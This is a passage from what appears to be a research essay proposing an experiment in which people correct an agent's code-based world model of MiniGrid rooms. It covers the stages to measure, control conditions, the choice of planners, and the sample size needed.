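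Editing a policy is also more direct. To send the robot round the door, a person writes an instruction to turn when a door is ahead, and the robot follows it without a planner. With a world model, the person states a fact about the door and relies on the planner to choose the right action. However, the fact remains useful when the goal changes, while the instruction to turn would be a mistake if the new goal were to open the door. The LEAPS results therefore show that non-experts can repair short, readable programs with immediate feedback, but not how often an edit to a 250-line world model would have the intended effect.

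### A test of the whole chain

A direct test could start with an agent whose learned program reproduces every stored transition from a set of small MiniGrid-style rooms. The researchers would then change one fact, such as the number of toggles a door needs, and tell the participants but not the agent. Some participants would edit the code themselves, and others would describe the correction to a language model that edits it for them. The researchers would record what happens at each stage so they can trace a failure to its source.

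| Stage | Measurement | Result to expect for the stiff door |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to code | Tests that the participant has not seen | The door opens at toggle n and not before |
| Code to predictions | Comparison of the old and new programs over many states | Only predictions about opening this door change |
| Predictions to choice | The planner's route before and after the edit | The route changes at n = 6 but not at n = 2 |
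| Choice to action | The agent's actions in the real room | The agent takes the route that the planner chose |
| Later learning | The same four measurements after more episodes | A true correction stays and a false one goes |

The rooms should include cases where the right response is to change nothing. If every correction in the study called for a new route, an agent that avoided any door mentioned in an edit would get a perfect score. Including both n = 2 and n = 6 prevents this. The tie at n = 5 is unsuitable for scoring, but it can show how a planner breaks ties.

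Each edited program should be tested with several planners: a full search, a depth-limited search, and a language model that reads the code and chooses actions itself. If an edit works with the full search but fails with the language model, the person's code is probably fine. If it fails with all three, the code is more likely to be at fault.

Three control conditions would help to interpret the results. In the first, the researchers write a correct edit themselves, to see how much goes wrong even when the person makes no mistake. In the second, someone renames a variable without changing any prediction. Any difference in behaviour is then noise, or comes from a language model reacting to the wording of the code. In the third, the agent receives no correction and has to discover the stiff door by itself, so the researchers can count how many actions the correction saved.

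To study later learning, the researchers would copy the agent right after the edit and switch learning off in one of the two copies. Half the corrections should be false, because otherwise a learning loop that never removes a person's edit would look ideal. The rooms should also vary in whether old records contradict the edit and whether another route exists, since both affect whether an edit survives in an agent like WorldCoder.

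The results should appear stage by stage as well as in total:

```
P(edit works) = P(code is right)
                × P(predictions are right, given the code)
                × P(choice is right, given the predictions)
                × P(action is right, given the choice)
```

If each of these probabilities were 90%, only 66% of edits would succeed at every step. The share of episodes with the right route could be higher, because some wrong edits produce the right route, as the change to `is_free` did. A study that measured only behaviour would count those edits as successes.

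Such a study would need far more than three participants. It would need about 40 independent edits in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Edits by the same person are not fully independent, so the edits should come from many people.
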